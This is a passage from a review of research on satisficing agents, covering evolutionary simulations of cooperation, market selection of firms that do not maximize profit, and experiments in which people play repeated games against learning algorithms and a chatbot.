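2. **Starting aspirations rise.** The average passed 2 after about 376,000 generations. This stage was slow because a slightly higher starting aspiration only saves a few rounds of defection in each game.
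3. **Learning slows down.** Players that start out as win-stay, lose-shift no longer need to learn it. When such a player meets a modest learner, fast learning can even drag its own aspiration below 2 and delay cooperation.

A lone learner gains little in the first stage because it has no other learner to cooperate with, but learning becomes an advantage once there are at least two learners. After the third stage, h drifted at random because any starting aspiration between 2 and 4 produced cooperation almost immediately, whether or not the player learned.

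Biologists call this pattern the Baldwin effect: learning lets individuals acquire a useful behavior, and evolution later makes the behavior innate. In the standard version, learning then declines because it carries a fitness penalty. Tanabe and Masuda reproduced this decline by subtracting c × h from each player's average payoff, where h is the learning speed. At c = 10, a learning speed of 0.1 reduces the payoff by 1 point per round, half of what a pair gains by moving from mutual defection to cooperation. Cooperation still evolved, but more slowly. At c = 15 and above, learning often failed to spread.

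For cooperation to evolve and last, mistakes must be neither too rare nor too common. Without mistakes, two learners that start with low aspirations settle on mutual defection and stay there. At an error rate of 10 percent, modest players can invade a win-stay, lose-shift population, so cooperation doesn't last. At 5 percent, cooperation still evolved, but the second stage took about 695,000 generations on average.

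These averages are rough, because the simulations needed so much computation that Tanabe and Masuda did only five runs per setting. With smaller mutations in aspirations, the second stage took more than 900,000 generations on average, and one run hadn't completed it after two million. Cooperation also took considerably longer to evolve when players started by cooperating instead of defecting.

The bigger limitation is that every agent in this population is a satisficer. The simulations show which aspiration levels and learning speeds selection favors, but not whether satisficers could survive against tit-for-tat, Q-learning or a forward-looking optimizer. Mutants also differed only slightly from their parents, so a greedy player, for example, could not suddenly appear among modest ones.

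### Populations that revise by satisficing

Whether selection favors satisficers is a separate question from what happens when a whole population revises its behavior by satisficing. In Tanabe and Masuda's model, players use an aspiration rule within each game, but the traits themselves spread because players copy those who earn more. Aspiration dynamics involve no copying. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* describes a process in which a randomly chosen individual compares its payoff with its own aspiration and either keeps its strategy or switches. Such models assume that everyone is a satisficer, so we can't use them to determine whether satisficers would outlast optimizers.

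We can use evolutionary models to test whether satisficing leads to more cooperation than copying does. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) compares the two in a public goods game. Each of N players either contributes an amount or keeps it. The contributions are multiplied by r and shared equally among all players, including those who gave nothing.

Contributing one unit returns r/N to the contributor, so it raises the contributor's own payoff if r is larger than N. But a free rider always earns more than a contributor in the same group. For example, suppose four players have one unit each, r is 5 and two of them contribute. The contributors gain 1.5 each and the free riders gain 2.5. A free rider that started contributing would gain 2.75. If players copy whoever earns more, though, the contributors will become free riders.

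Foster and colleagues proved that in any two-action game where every defector earns more than every cooperator, copying can't produce an average contribution rate above one half. The theorem covers two standard models, both with random mutations that favor neither action. In the Moran process, a random individual adopts the strategy of someone chosen with probability proportional to fitness, which rises with payoff. In Fermi imitation, which Tanabe and Masuda also used, two random players compare payoffs.

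The proof starts from a population in which all payoffs are equal. Cooperation and defection are then interchangeable, so players cooperate exactly half the time in the long run. Real payoffs make every switch to defection more likely than in this neutral population and every switch to cooperation less likely. In the neutral population, having more cooperators today never leads to fewer tomorrow, so these differences can't cancel out over time, and the long-run cooperation rate under real payoffs can't be above one half.

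Satisficers have been studied through calculations, but no such theorem exists for them. Foster and colleagues computed the long-run outcome for 280,000 combinations of settings in groups of two to eight players. Satisficers contributed more than half the time in 90 percent of the cases where r was larger than N, and in none of the cases where r was smaller.

Satisficing therefore raised the contribution rate above one half only in games where contributing was in each player's own interest, and even then the increase could be tiny. In simulations with 100 players and r at 1.3 times N, the rate was barely above one half. Foster and colleagues modeled myopic optimizers as players who compare their payoff with what the other action would have earned, and who make some mistakes. By their formula, with the noise settings of the larger simulations, such a player contributes an endowment of 2 units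 about 74 percent of the time if r is 1.3 times N, clearly more often than the satisficers, but only 16 percent of the time if r is half of N.

Satisficers' contribution rates rarely fall that low, because when nobody contributes, everyone gets 0 and many players become dissatisfied. But a rate near one half mostly reflects players switching back and forth. If the aspiration is too high for either action to meet, players abandon contributing about as readily as they abandon free riding. If it is low, free riders can be satisfied with what a few contributors provide.

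This result is much weaker than the near-complete cooperation that Karandikar and colleagues proved for pairs of satisficers. One reason is that these satisficers never fully settle, since a player whose payoff exactly equals its aspiration still switches half the time when its turn comes to reconsider. Another is that in a large group, one player's switch hardly changes anyone else's payoff, so a defector doesn't provoke the reaction that protects cooperation in a pair.

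Staying with the same partner also seems to matter. *Endogenous Selection of Aspiring and Rational rules in Coordination Games* (Dziubiński and Roy, 2007) compares two earlier models of satisficers in the prisoner's dilemma. In Palomino and Vega-Redondo's model, players meet a new random partner each time, and only some of them cooperate in the long run. In Dixon's model, pairs stay together, and every pair ends up with the highest joint payoff.

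The ceiling on copying is also consistent with Tanabe and Masuda's results. In the public goods game, players copy a single act, and free riding always yields a higher payoff than contributing. Players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead copy a way of reacting to a partner, and two win-stay, lose-shift players earn more together than two defectors.

Copying and satisficing can also work together. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, players interact with their neighbors and copy one of them only when dissatisfied. Moderate aspirations led to almost complete cooperation, even with a strong temptation to defect. With high aspirations, nearly everyone was dissatisfied, so the model behaved like ordinary copying and the benefit disappeared.

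### Populations of optimizers that learn to cooperate

Cooperation gives satisficers an evolutionary advantage only if their competitors don't cooperate. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) showed that a population of selfish, shortsighted optimizers can reach almost full cooperation if some of them learn faster than others.

Each player's strategy consists of two probabilities. Reciprocity, p, is the chance that the player cooperates after its partner cooperated, and forgiveness, q, is the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0. In every step, each of 2,500 players works out which small change in p and q would most increase its average payoff against the whole population, and adjusts its strategy in that direction. Its learning rate determines the size of the adjustment.

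A player who cooperates loses c and gives its partner b. If a player cooperates more often, a partner with probabilities p and q also cooperates more often, by p − q times as much. The player gains from the extra cooperation only if b(p − q) is larger than c. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, as in the main simulations, players gain by cooperating more with partners whose p − q is above 0.5 and less with everyone else.

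The players started with random strategies. When they all had a learning rate of 0.2, they ended up always defecting and earned almost nothing. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 but still averaged 0.2, they settled on generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives a defection about half the time. They then earned nearly 0.5 per round, close to the most they could all get.

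In both cases, forgiveness collapsed first, because a random population contains too few reciprocators to make cooperation worthwhile. Fast learners lost their reciprocity at the same time. Slow learners had barely changed by then, and in a population of defectors they did best by becoming less forgiving while remaining almost as reciprocal, so they ended up close to tit-for-tat. Once there were enough of them, the others also did better by reciprocating.

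Wolfe and Plotkin checked this explanation by changing the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. A population whose rates had varied until then still reached cooperation after they gave everyone the same low rate. A population that had started with equal rates still ended in defection after they introduced varied ones. Differences in learning speed matter early on, when they preserve reciprocity that would otherwise disappear.

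They also disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat. In 500 simulations of each kind, populations with varied learning rates always recovered and those with equal rates never did. Adding a little random noise to every player's updates also led a population with equal rates to cooperate, although two noisy learners on their own still ended up defecting.

An earlier model by McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin supports the same conclusion. As Wolfe and Plotkin describe it, two selfish learners that keep adapting to each other usually fail to reach the best joint outcome, but a large population can succeed if any two individuals rarely meet. Cooperation in that model depends on how brief each encounter is, and players meet and update one pair at a time, whereas in Wolfe and Plotkin's model everyone updates at once.

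We can't tell directly from either result how satisficers would do against such learners. Win-stay, lose-shift isn't among the strategies that Wolfe and Plotkin's players can learn, because it depends on a player's own last move as well as its partner's. But we can work out what would happen to a single satisficer that joined a population at generous tit-for-tat. At that point p − q equals c/b, so what a player gains from its partner's extra cooperation equals what it gives up by cooperating. Every strategy therefore earns 0.5 per round against the residents, and the satisficer would have neither an advantage nor a disadvantage.

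Wolfe and Plotkin's learners also know how small changes in strategy would affect their payoff against everyone else, which most satisficers do not know. A more realistic learner would have to estimate this from a sample of opponents, and Wolfe and Plotkin say the effect on the outcome is unknown.

### When optimizing has a cost

Dziubiński and Roy noted in 2007 that few researchers had studied satisficers playing against other types. Their model makes satisficers and other types compete directly. Apart from tournaments such as the one in which SALT took over the population, it is the work most relevant to whether satisficers survive.

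Players meet at random and play a coordination game. They get a high payoff if both choose H, a lower one if both choose L, and nothing if they choose differently. Satisficers share a fixed aspiration and may switch actions when their payoff falls short of it. Optimizers find out what the population is currently doing, which slightly reduces their payoff, and choose the best reply to it. Players move toward whichever of the two rules currently earns more on average.

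Suppose the payoffs are 4 for H and 3 for L, and acquiring information lowers an optimizer's payoff by 0.1. If everyone is a satisficer and plays H, each gets 4. The information has no value when everyone already does the same thing. An optimizer would also choose H and end up with 3.9, so optimizing dies out.

A high aspiration creates a second stable outcome in which both rules survive. The optimizers all play L. Some satisficers play H and others L, because those who get only the lower payoff are dissatisfied and keep experimenting. Their experiments often cause mismatches, and the resulting losses offset the optimizers' information cost.

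When satisficers have a low aspiration, optimizers die out from any starting point. The satisficers may still do poorly, because once they have settled on L, they can be satisfied with its payoff and stay there.

The result depends entirely on optimizers giving up some of their payoff to get information. Dziubiński and Roy point out that optimizers could otherwise never earn less than satisficers on average. For the same reason, the model doesn't carry over to the prisoner's dilemma with random partners, where defecting is the best response whatever the partner does, so a best responder needs no information. The model's optimizers are also myopic and have no lasting partners, so they can neither build cooperation nor repeatedly exploit a partner.

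DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, studied the cost of optimizing more generally. Their players either commit to a fixed action or choose a best reply. Those who choose a best reply may care about the other player's payoff as well as their own, and each player knows the other's preferences or fixed action.

In the game they use, two players choose numbers a and b, and the first player's payoff is a(κb + m − a). When κ is positive, each player benefits if the other chooses a higher number. With κ = 0.5 and m = 1, two selfish optimizers choose 0.67 and get 0.44 each. If each values the other's payoff a third as much as its own, they choose 0.75 and get 0.47. Earlier work had found that this degree of altruism is evolutionarily stable, but only by assuming that everyone optimizes.

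DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that in a single game, any payoff penalty for optimizing, however small, reverses this result. The only evolutionarily stable strategy is then to always play 0.67. This is the same choice a selfish optimizer makes against another selfish optimizer, but a player who always plays 0.67 avoids the penalty.

Optimizing can win when players face several games, because an optimizer can use the same preferences in all of them, while a fixed-action player needs a separate action for each. In simulations with two games, with κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5, populations settled on optimizing once each extra action reduced a player's payoff by about 0.0015. The optimizers' preferences were altruistic or spiteful, depending on which game was more common. When the two games were almost identical, a single fixed action worked in both and optimizing died out.

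The cost per action had to be about 150 times the fixed cost of optimizing, which DiGiovanni and colleagues admitted might look unrealistic. They argued that a player invests in the ability to optimize only once, but has to learn a new habit for every situation and recognize when to use it. The simulations had only ten players and 30 rounds of evolution.

The model doesn't include satisficers, and they don't clearly belong to either of its groups. An aspiration rule needs less calculation than finding a best reply, but unlike a fixed action it can carry over from one game to another, because the player searches until an action's payoff meets its target. Satisficers could therefore have an advantage over both groups if searching takes little effort. But a suitable aspiration in one game may be far too high or too low in another, and a satisficer that needed a separate target for each game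 would have the same disadvantage as the fixed-action players.

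## Whether markets weed out firms that do not maximize profit

Firms that earn more can expand, and firms that keep losing money have to close, so competition might eliminate satisficing firms even if no firm copies another. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes its best-known version, Milton Friedman's from 1953. Friedman argued that a business prospers if its behavior happens to match rational profit maximization, and otherwise loses resources and needs outside money to survive. Economists could then treat firms as profit maximizers even if no manager calculated a maximum.

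Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had made the weaker claim that a firm needs a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible one, and only has to do better than its actual competitors. Market selection then works like an aspiration level of zero profit, so any firm above that level can stay, no matter how much more it could have earned.

Alchian also warned against taking long survival as proof of good decisions. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. At one toss per second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years, purely by luck. Alchian didn't expect firms to find the best policy by trial and error either. When conditions keep changing, a firm can't compare the results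 of different actions and can only tell whether a result is tolerable.

*Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (Winter 1971) models a competitive industry of satisficers, firms that search for a better method only when profits fall short. Such an industry can still become efficient. Suppose most firms make a product for $5 per unit, a few have a method that costs $4, and the price is $6. Every firm makes money, so none searches. But profitable firms expand, and the extra supply lowers the price. Once it drops below $5, the high-cost firms lose money and must find the cheaper method or close.

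If no firm had known the $4 method, the price would have stopped falling at $5, and no firm would have had a reason to look for a better method. An industry of satisficers therefore needs a few firms that try new things without being forced to, the "innovating remnant" of Winter's title. Winter and Richard Nelson later added that the most profitable decision rule may depend on market conditions, which change as some firms grow and others shrink.

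### Hurting a rival more than oneself

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that Friedman's argument can fail when firms have market power, meaning their own decisions affect the price. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but it may still outlast a profit maximizer if doing so hurts the maximizer more.

We can see this in the duopoly from earlier, where the price is 12 minus total output. Suppose each firm also has fixed costs of 14 per period.

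| Outputs (aggressive firm, maximizer) | Price | Profits after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 4 | 2, 2 |
| 5, 4 | 3 | 1, −2 |
| 5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5, −1.75 |

The first row is the Nash equilibrium. In the second, the aggressive firm raises its output to 5, which lowers its own profit by 1 and the maximizer's by 4. The maximizer's best reply is to cut its output to 3.5, but it still loses money. If it runs out of cash, the aggressive firm is the only one left in the market.

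The loser in this example is a myopic optimizer that takes its rival's output as given. Once this optimizer has adjusted, the aggressive firm earns more than it did in the equilibrium, so a forward-looking optimizer would also have chosen a large output. A satisficer can get the same result without planning. If it happens to produce 5 units and is satisfied with a profit of 1, it keeps producing 5, and the optimizer cuts its output. The optimizer could instead produce 5 units too. Each firm would then lose 4 per period, and the one with more cash would survive.

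If firms care only about earning more than their rival, each produces 6 in this market and the price falls to zero. The firm with the larger output earns more whenever the price is above zero, and an output of 6 gives a firm the biggest lead whatever its rival does. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, describes a similar result that Vega-Redondo published in 1997, in which firms that imitate the most successful competitor in their own market keep raising output until they reach the perfectly competitive outcome.

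### Maximizing payouts can lead to ruin

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) presents a model in which a profit-maximizing firm is certain to go bankrupt eventually, even without a hostile rival, while firms with other policies may survive forever.

Here, profit means the expected total of all payouts to a firm's owners, with later payouts discounted at the market interest rate. Earnings vary randomly, and a firm fails when its cash runs out. A cash reserve protects against losses, but each additional dollar adds less protection than the one before, and the owners would rather have the money now. The profit-maximizing policy is therefore to pay out all cash above a certain level. Because the reserve can never grow beyond that level, a run of losses will eventually use it up.

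A firm can instead pay out a fixed amount w per year that is less than its average earnings m. If it starts with cash y and its yearly earnings have variance s, its chance of surviving forever is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s).

The table applies this model's formulas to a firm whose annual earnings average $10 million with a standard deviation of $20 million, at an interest rate of 5 percent. The firm starts with $84 million in cash, and a maximizer would pay out any cash above that amount.

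| Policy | Expected value of payouts | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out everything above $84 million | $200 million | 0% |
| Pay $8 million a year | $134 million | 57% |
| Pay $5 million a year | $94 million | 88% |

The last two firms resemble satisficers, since they pay their owners a set amount and keep the rest. But they are worth much less to investors, who might prefer to put their money elsewhere. Dutta and Radner answer that some firms can offer more than the market return. The founder of such a firm can pay investors what they would get elsewhere and leave his own share in the firm as an extra reserve. Dutta and Radner accept the market selection argument only if anyone can instantly set up any number of equally productive firms, because investors would then fund only maximizers.

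If new firms keep entering, those that never fail accumulate, while the number of maximizers levels off. The maximizers' share of all firms therefore falls toward zero, but the decline can be extremely slow. The maximizer in the table lasts about 120 years on average, so if equal numbers of maximizers and firms paying $5 million a year entered every year, maximizers would still make up more than a tenth of all firms after a thousand years.

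The result also depends on what counts as profit. Nelson and Winter counted a firm's earnings, whether or not the owners receive them. A firm that maximized earnings would keep all its cash as protection against failure, and Dutta and Radner acknowledge that the market would then select maximizers. Their own definition is closer to how investors value a company, but they assume that a firm in trouble can't raise more money cheaply. If it always could, a run of losses would not necessarily put it out of business.

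### Aiming for average profit

Dixon models an economy of many identical markets with two firms each. The firms are satisficers under pressure from the capital market. A firm that earns less than the economy's average profit risks bankruptcy, a takeover or the replacement of its managers, so in the long run its aspiration level must be at least that average.

Dixon proved that firms in practically all markets end up colluding, provided that firms in some markets collude at some point. Two satisficers can reach collusion on their own, but here profits in the rest of the economy push them toward it. Colluding firms earn the most that two firms can earn with equal shares, so they are always satisfied. Other firms may be satisfied for a while, but the average profit rises as more firms collude, and eventually they fall below it and start experimenting. Some of them then collude too, which raises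 the average further.

In the duopoly above, without fixed costs, the Nash equilibrium pays each firm 16 and collusion pays 18. Dixon simulated such an economy with 21 possible outputs. At first, more markets settled on the Nash equilibrium than on collusion, because 16 was still above the average profit. Once the average passed 16, firms in those markets began to experiment. Average profit fell sharply at such times because random outputs earn little, but it trended upward overall. Progress was slow because two firms choosing at random have only a 1 in 441 chance of both choosing the collusive output.

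There are no optimizers in this economy, but we can calculate how one would do. Suppose nearly all markets collude, so that the average profit is close to 18, and one market contains a satisficer and an optimizer. If the satisficer searches at random over the same range as in Dixon's simulation, its output averages about 4.2. The optimizer's best fixed output is then 3.9, which earns it about 15.2 per period. Against this output the satisficer can earn at most 16.4, which is below the average profit, so it never stops searching and earns about 13.4 per period on average.

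The optimizer earns more than the satisficer it competes with, so it would win a contest between the two. But investors comparing it with firms elsewhere would want to withdraw their money, because it earns less than the average firm in the economy. A patient optimizer that knew the satisficer's rule could earn more by leading it to collude.

Dixon's theorem requires disappointed firms to try every possible output now and then. If they always switched to their best reply instead, collusion wouldn't spread. The theorem also requires the markets to be alike. If one firm in each pair has higher costs, it may earn less than average even when colluding, and it will then keep experimenting unless investors accept a lower return.

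### When selection favors maximizers

Friedman's argument works best when firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. Blume and Easley proved that if two owners are equally patient and one runs a profit-maximizing firm with a consistently higher return, the other firm's share of total capital shrinks to zero. They assumed that the lower-return firm doesn't become more productive per dollar as it invests more.

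Small differences in returns compound. If two firms start with equal capital and reinvest the same fraction of their revenue, but one earns 10 percent a year and the other 8 percent, the weaker firm's capital halves relative to the stronger one's about every 38 years. After 250 years, it is about 1 percent as large. But a firm with a worse decision rule can still grow faster if its owner is more patient and reinvests more. A firm that earns 8 percent and reinvests 97 percent of its revenue grows by 4.8 percent a year, while one that earns 10 percent and reinvests 95 percent grows by 4.5 percent.

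Efficient firms can also lose when prices fluctuate. Blume and Easley simulated an economy with two goods that people want in nearly fixed proportions, so the price of a good collapses when there is too much of it. Two efficient firms each specialized in one good, and two less efficient firms produced more of a mixture. When the goods were strong enough complements, only the inefficient firms survived. In a related simulation, an efficient newcomer that started with a third of all capital lost everything to the inefficient firms.

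A wasteful firm can outgrow efficient ones because growth compounds. Suppose two firms each specialize in a different good and alternate between doubling their capital and losing half of it, so that one gains when the other loses. After two periods, both are back where they started. A firm that always divided its capital equally between the two goods would grow by 25 percent per period. It could waste a tenth of its revenue and still grow by 12.5 percent, faster than either specialist. Blume and Easley note that the efficient firms in their example would win if they merged, because they could then move capital between the two goods.

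Outside investors could also move capital to where it is most productive, but they would need accurate forecasts. If all investors predicted prices perfectly, inefficient firms would never get funding, so there would be none for competition to eliminate. Investors who forecast wrongly can keep inefficient firms in business and may even get richer than better-informed investors.

In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an investor makes forecasts that would be correct if everyone else shared them. This investor ends up with all the wealth only if they start with more than about 99.94 percent of it. But investors who also anticipate other people's mistakes prevail in the examples where everyone is equally patient and has the same attitude to risk. Blume and Easley consider such foresight unrealistic because it requires knowing how everyone else in the economy behaves.

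### How entry removes slack

A satisficing firm can survive its mistakes as long as it has slack, meaning profit it can afford to lose. Free entry reduces slack. Suppose firms in the duopoly above have fixed costs of only 5, and new firms enter whenever they can make a profit in the resulting Nash equilibrium. If one firm then produces d units too many or too few, its profit falls by d², assuming the others don't react.

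| Firms in the market | Profit of each after fixed costs | Largest error that avoids a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 3.3 units |
| 3 | 4 | 2 units |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.9 units |

A fifth firm would leave every firm with a loss, so entry stops at four. With two firms, each firm's best output is 4 units, but a firm can produce anything from about 0.7 to 7.3 and stay in business. With four firms, the best output is 2.4 units, and a firm must produce between about 1.5 and 3.3 to stay in business.

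Dixon's model leaves out entry, which would also threaten the firms that collude in it. If two colluding firms produce 3 units each, a third can enter and do the same, making a profit of 4 after fixed costs at the new price of 3. Each colluder's profit before fixed costs then drops from 18 to 9. A firm that has ruined its rival by overproducing likewise gains little if a new rival soon enters.

But entry puts satisficers under pressure only if the newcomers are more efficient. In the example with the $5 and $4 methods, existing firms would be safe however many new firms used the $5 method. Newcomers also need money, and Blume and Easley's efficient entrant failed even with a large amount of it. A satisficer is most at risk where capable competitors can enter cheaply and investors can easily move their money to them. Where setting up a firm is expensive and few firms share the market, a satisficer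 can survive for a long time on merely adequate profits, especially if its owners let it keep a large cash reserve.

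## Experiments with human players

People who play repeatedly against a simple learning program often find ways to exploit it, even without being told what rule it follows. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Rage Against the Machines* with a Cournot duopoly, a market like the one in the previous section, in which two firms choose their outputs at the same time.

In the experiment, the price was 109 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. These are the main benchmarks:

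| Outcome | Outputs | Profits per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 36, 36 | 1,296, 1,296 |
| Collusion | 27, 27 | 1,458, 1,458 |
| One firm leads, the other follows | 54, 27 | 1,458, 729 |
| Perfect competition | 54, 54 | 0, 0 |

A firm leads by sticking to a large output until its rival adapts. The follower's best reply to an output of 54 is 27, which earns it half the leader's profit.

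The experiment had 681 participants, 631 on the internet and 50 in a laboratory in Bonn. They knew that they were playing against a computer, but not which of five programs it was running:

- **Best response** chose the most profitable output against the person's last output.
- **Fictitious play** chose the most profitable output against everything the person had done so far.
- **Imitation** repeated whichever firm's last output had earned more.
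- **Reinforcement learning** chose at random, favoring outputs that had earned the most in total, along with similar outputs.
- **Trial and error** changed its output by 4 units every round, continuing in the same direction if its profit rose and turning back if it fell.

Each game lasted 40 rounds. The laboratory players received money in proportion to their profits, about 10 euros for half an hour, while the internet players competed for a place on a high-score list. The table shows average outputs in the laboratory. As in the earlier duopoly, the firm that produces more earns more, as long as the price is above cost.

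| Program | People's output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 48.7 | 29.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 42.8 | 37.6 |
| Fictitious play | 41.3 | 33.8 |
| Trial and error | 38.5 | 35.0 |
| Imitation | 40.3 | 45.4 |

People earned more than every program except imitation. Against best response, fictitious play, and trial and error, first-time players averaged slightly less than the Nash profit of 1,296. They earned less against reinforcement learning, and less than half as much against imitation. Fictitious play did best among the programs, and its profit settled above 1,000.

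### How people steered the programs

Dürsch and colleagues call the players' main method strategic teaching: giving up some profit now to change what the opponent does later. The simplest way was to keep output high until the opponent cut its own. One player produced 55 units in all 40 rounds, and the best-response program soon cut its output to around 27. Among people facing that program, 19 percent of first-time players and 32 percent of repeat players produced at least 50 units in nearly every round.

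Another player found something better, a cycle of four outputs. Without the program's random noise, it works like this:

| Person's output | Program's output | Person's profit | Program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |

The player floods the market at a small loss, and the program responds by producing nothing in the next round. The player then earns high profits while the program gradually resumes production. The player's comment was "tricked him". The player averages 1,520 per round over the cycle, more than the 1,458 from steady leadership and almost as much as the 1,522 from the best possible cycle. The program averages only about 421. This resembles pumping, although the exploited agent is a myopic optimizer.

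Such planning extended beyond a few clever players. Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player who always knew the program's next output and chose the best reply to it, ignoring the effect on later rounds. Repeat players earned more on average than this simulated player against the best-response, reinforcement-learning, and trial-and-error programs. Because they didn't know the program's next output, they could do this only by influencing its future behavior.

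### Two programs that resemble satisficers

Reinforcement learning and trial and error come closest to satisficing, because they use only their own past outputs and profits. Trial and error uses its last profit as its aspiration level, which corresponds to λ = 0 in the aspiration rule. But after a success it changes its output in the same direction again, whereas a satisficer would keep the same output. Against a rival that keeps producing 54, its profit is highest at 27, the follower's output, so it drifts toward that. Satisficers in the battle of the sexes have the same weakness when they accept the worse of two good outcomes.

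Reinforcement learning has no explicit aspiration level, but any positive profit makes the program more likely to choose the same output again, so its aspiration level is effectively zero. The program also adds up profits over the whole game, so later results have less and less influence, and it can get stuck at a poor output.

The most successful player averaged 2,117 per round, helped by the program getting stuck at outputs of around 10. The best reply to 10 is 49, which earns the player 2,401 and the program 490. A satisficer with an aspiration near the Nash profit would have kept searching. Nine of the ten highest scorers played against reinforcement learning, but they needed luck because no player could control where the program got stuck.

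### Why imitation resisted

A person who tries to lead an imitator ends up following it. Suppose the person produces 54 and the imitator 36. The person earns 972 and the imitator 648, so the imitator raises its output to 54. If the person stays at 54, neither earns anything. The person's best reply is to cut back to 27, which earns the person 729 and the imitator 1,458, so the imitator keeps producing 54.

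The best a person can do is avoid giving the imitator a large output to copy. Some repeat players seem to have learned this, since 16 percent of them started with outputs of 30 or less, compared with 1 percent of first-time players. A programming error made the imitator produce slightly less than intended, so a correct version would probably have been harder to beat.

Imitation resisted exploitation, but both sides' profits fell over the course of the game. An imitator survives in the sense that it keeps up with its opponent, but a population of imitators would earn low profits because imitation would push them toward perfect competition, as Vega-Redondo described.

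### A satisficing algorithm that talks

The five programs were simple, and none was designed to cooperate. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues tested people against S++, the algorithm that uses an aspiration level to choose between expert strategies. They had first compared 25 algorithms in 144 types of two-player game, with matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. S++ had the best average rank, and the S-algorithm came fifth. Win-stay, lose-shift did well in the prisoner's dilemma but came 20th because it couldn't adapt to other games.

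S++ was less successful with people. In four games, each lasting at least 50 rounds, S++ and its human partners reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. Pairs of people didn't cooperate reliably in these games either. To cover games other than the prisoner's dilemma, Crandall and colleagues defined mutual cooperation as the outcome with the highest product of the two players' gains over their maximin values, which favors outcomes that are both efficient and fair.

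The researchers suspected that the missing element was cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that have no direct effect on payoffs. They built a version called S#, which announces the plan of its current expert strategy. It also favors experts that fit its partner's latest proposal, as long as they could meet its aspiration level. A partner could abuse this by proposing cooperation and then defecting, so S# gives less weight to proposals from partners who don't follow through.

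In the final study, 66 people played chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or S#, and could choose messages only from a fixed list. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated as often without messages as pairs of people did with them.

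Crandall and colleagues attributed this advantage to S# rarely abandoning cooperation once it was established and usually doing what it had announced. Many people broke off cooperation or failed to keep their word, and those who broke it off almost always earned less as a result. The researchers estimated that pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# if the people had maintained cooperation and kept their word as consistently as S# did.

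The result supports satisficing, because S#'s loyalty comes from repeating what has met its aspiration. More conventional methods of selecting among the same experts did well in far fewer settings. But S#, like S++, is partly an optimizer. Its cooperation rate also doesn't measure how well it would do against people determined to exploit it, like the most inventive players in the Cournot experiment.

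### When high aspirations get in the way

Starting with a high aspiration helps two satisficers find a good outcome, but it can prevent cooperation with a cautious person. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020) studied a game in which two players take turns picking blocks worth different amounts of money. They can settle for a safe compromise that gives both a fairly good set every round, or alternate who gets the most valuable set. Alternating pays more, but the player who gives way first has to trust the other to return the favor.

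Twenty pairs of people played 15 rounds. Those who could talk earned $1.08 per person per round, compared with $0.67 for those who couldn't. None of the ten silent pairs took turns getting the best set, and most settled on the safe compromise. Pairs of S# agents often learned to take turns even without talking. But a person and S# often failed to cooperate when they played in silence.

Whiting and colleagues attribute this to how S# rules out strategies. In early rounds its aspiration is too high for the safe compromise, so it pursues only taking turns or always getting the best set. Lower payoffs would become acceptable once its aspiration fell, but 15 rounds leave little time for that. With λ = 0.99, the value in Crandall's 2014 version of S++, an aspiration moves only 14 percent of the way toward a constant payoff in 15 rounds.

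More recent experiments have tested other kinds of machine partner. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024), people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against learning algorithms that either mimicked humans or maximized profit. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behavior better when they faced the profit maximizers. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar, 2026), 234 people played the same game with the chatbot GPT-5.2. When they could chat with it beforehand, they cooperated no less than with a human partner. But while they tended to respond in kind to a person, they tended to cooperate with the chatbot whatever it did, which an optimizer could exploit.

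### Are people satisficers?

If people are satisficers, these experiments are also about how satisficers treat each other. Some evidence comes from experiments in which each person plays the prisoner's dilemma with several neighbors at once and must make the same move against all of them. People who cooperated in the last round are more likely to cooperate again if many neighbors also cooperated, while people who defected pay little attention to what their neighbors did. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

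*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) reproduced the pattern with simulated satisficers that never see what their neighbors do. Like the players in Macy and Flache's simulations, each has a fixed aspiration and adjusts its probability of cooperating after every round. In this model, the adjustment depends on the player's average payoff from all its neighbors. The table applies the study's formula to a player with an aspiration of 0.5 and a 50 percent probability of cooperating. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the learning sensitivity (β = 0.4) is one of the values the study used.

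| Player's last move | New probability if no neighbor cooperated | New probability if all four did |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 40% | 88% |
| Defected | 40% | 3% |

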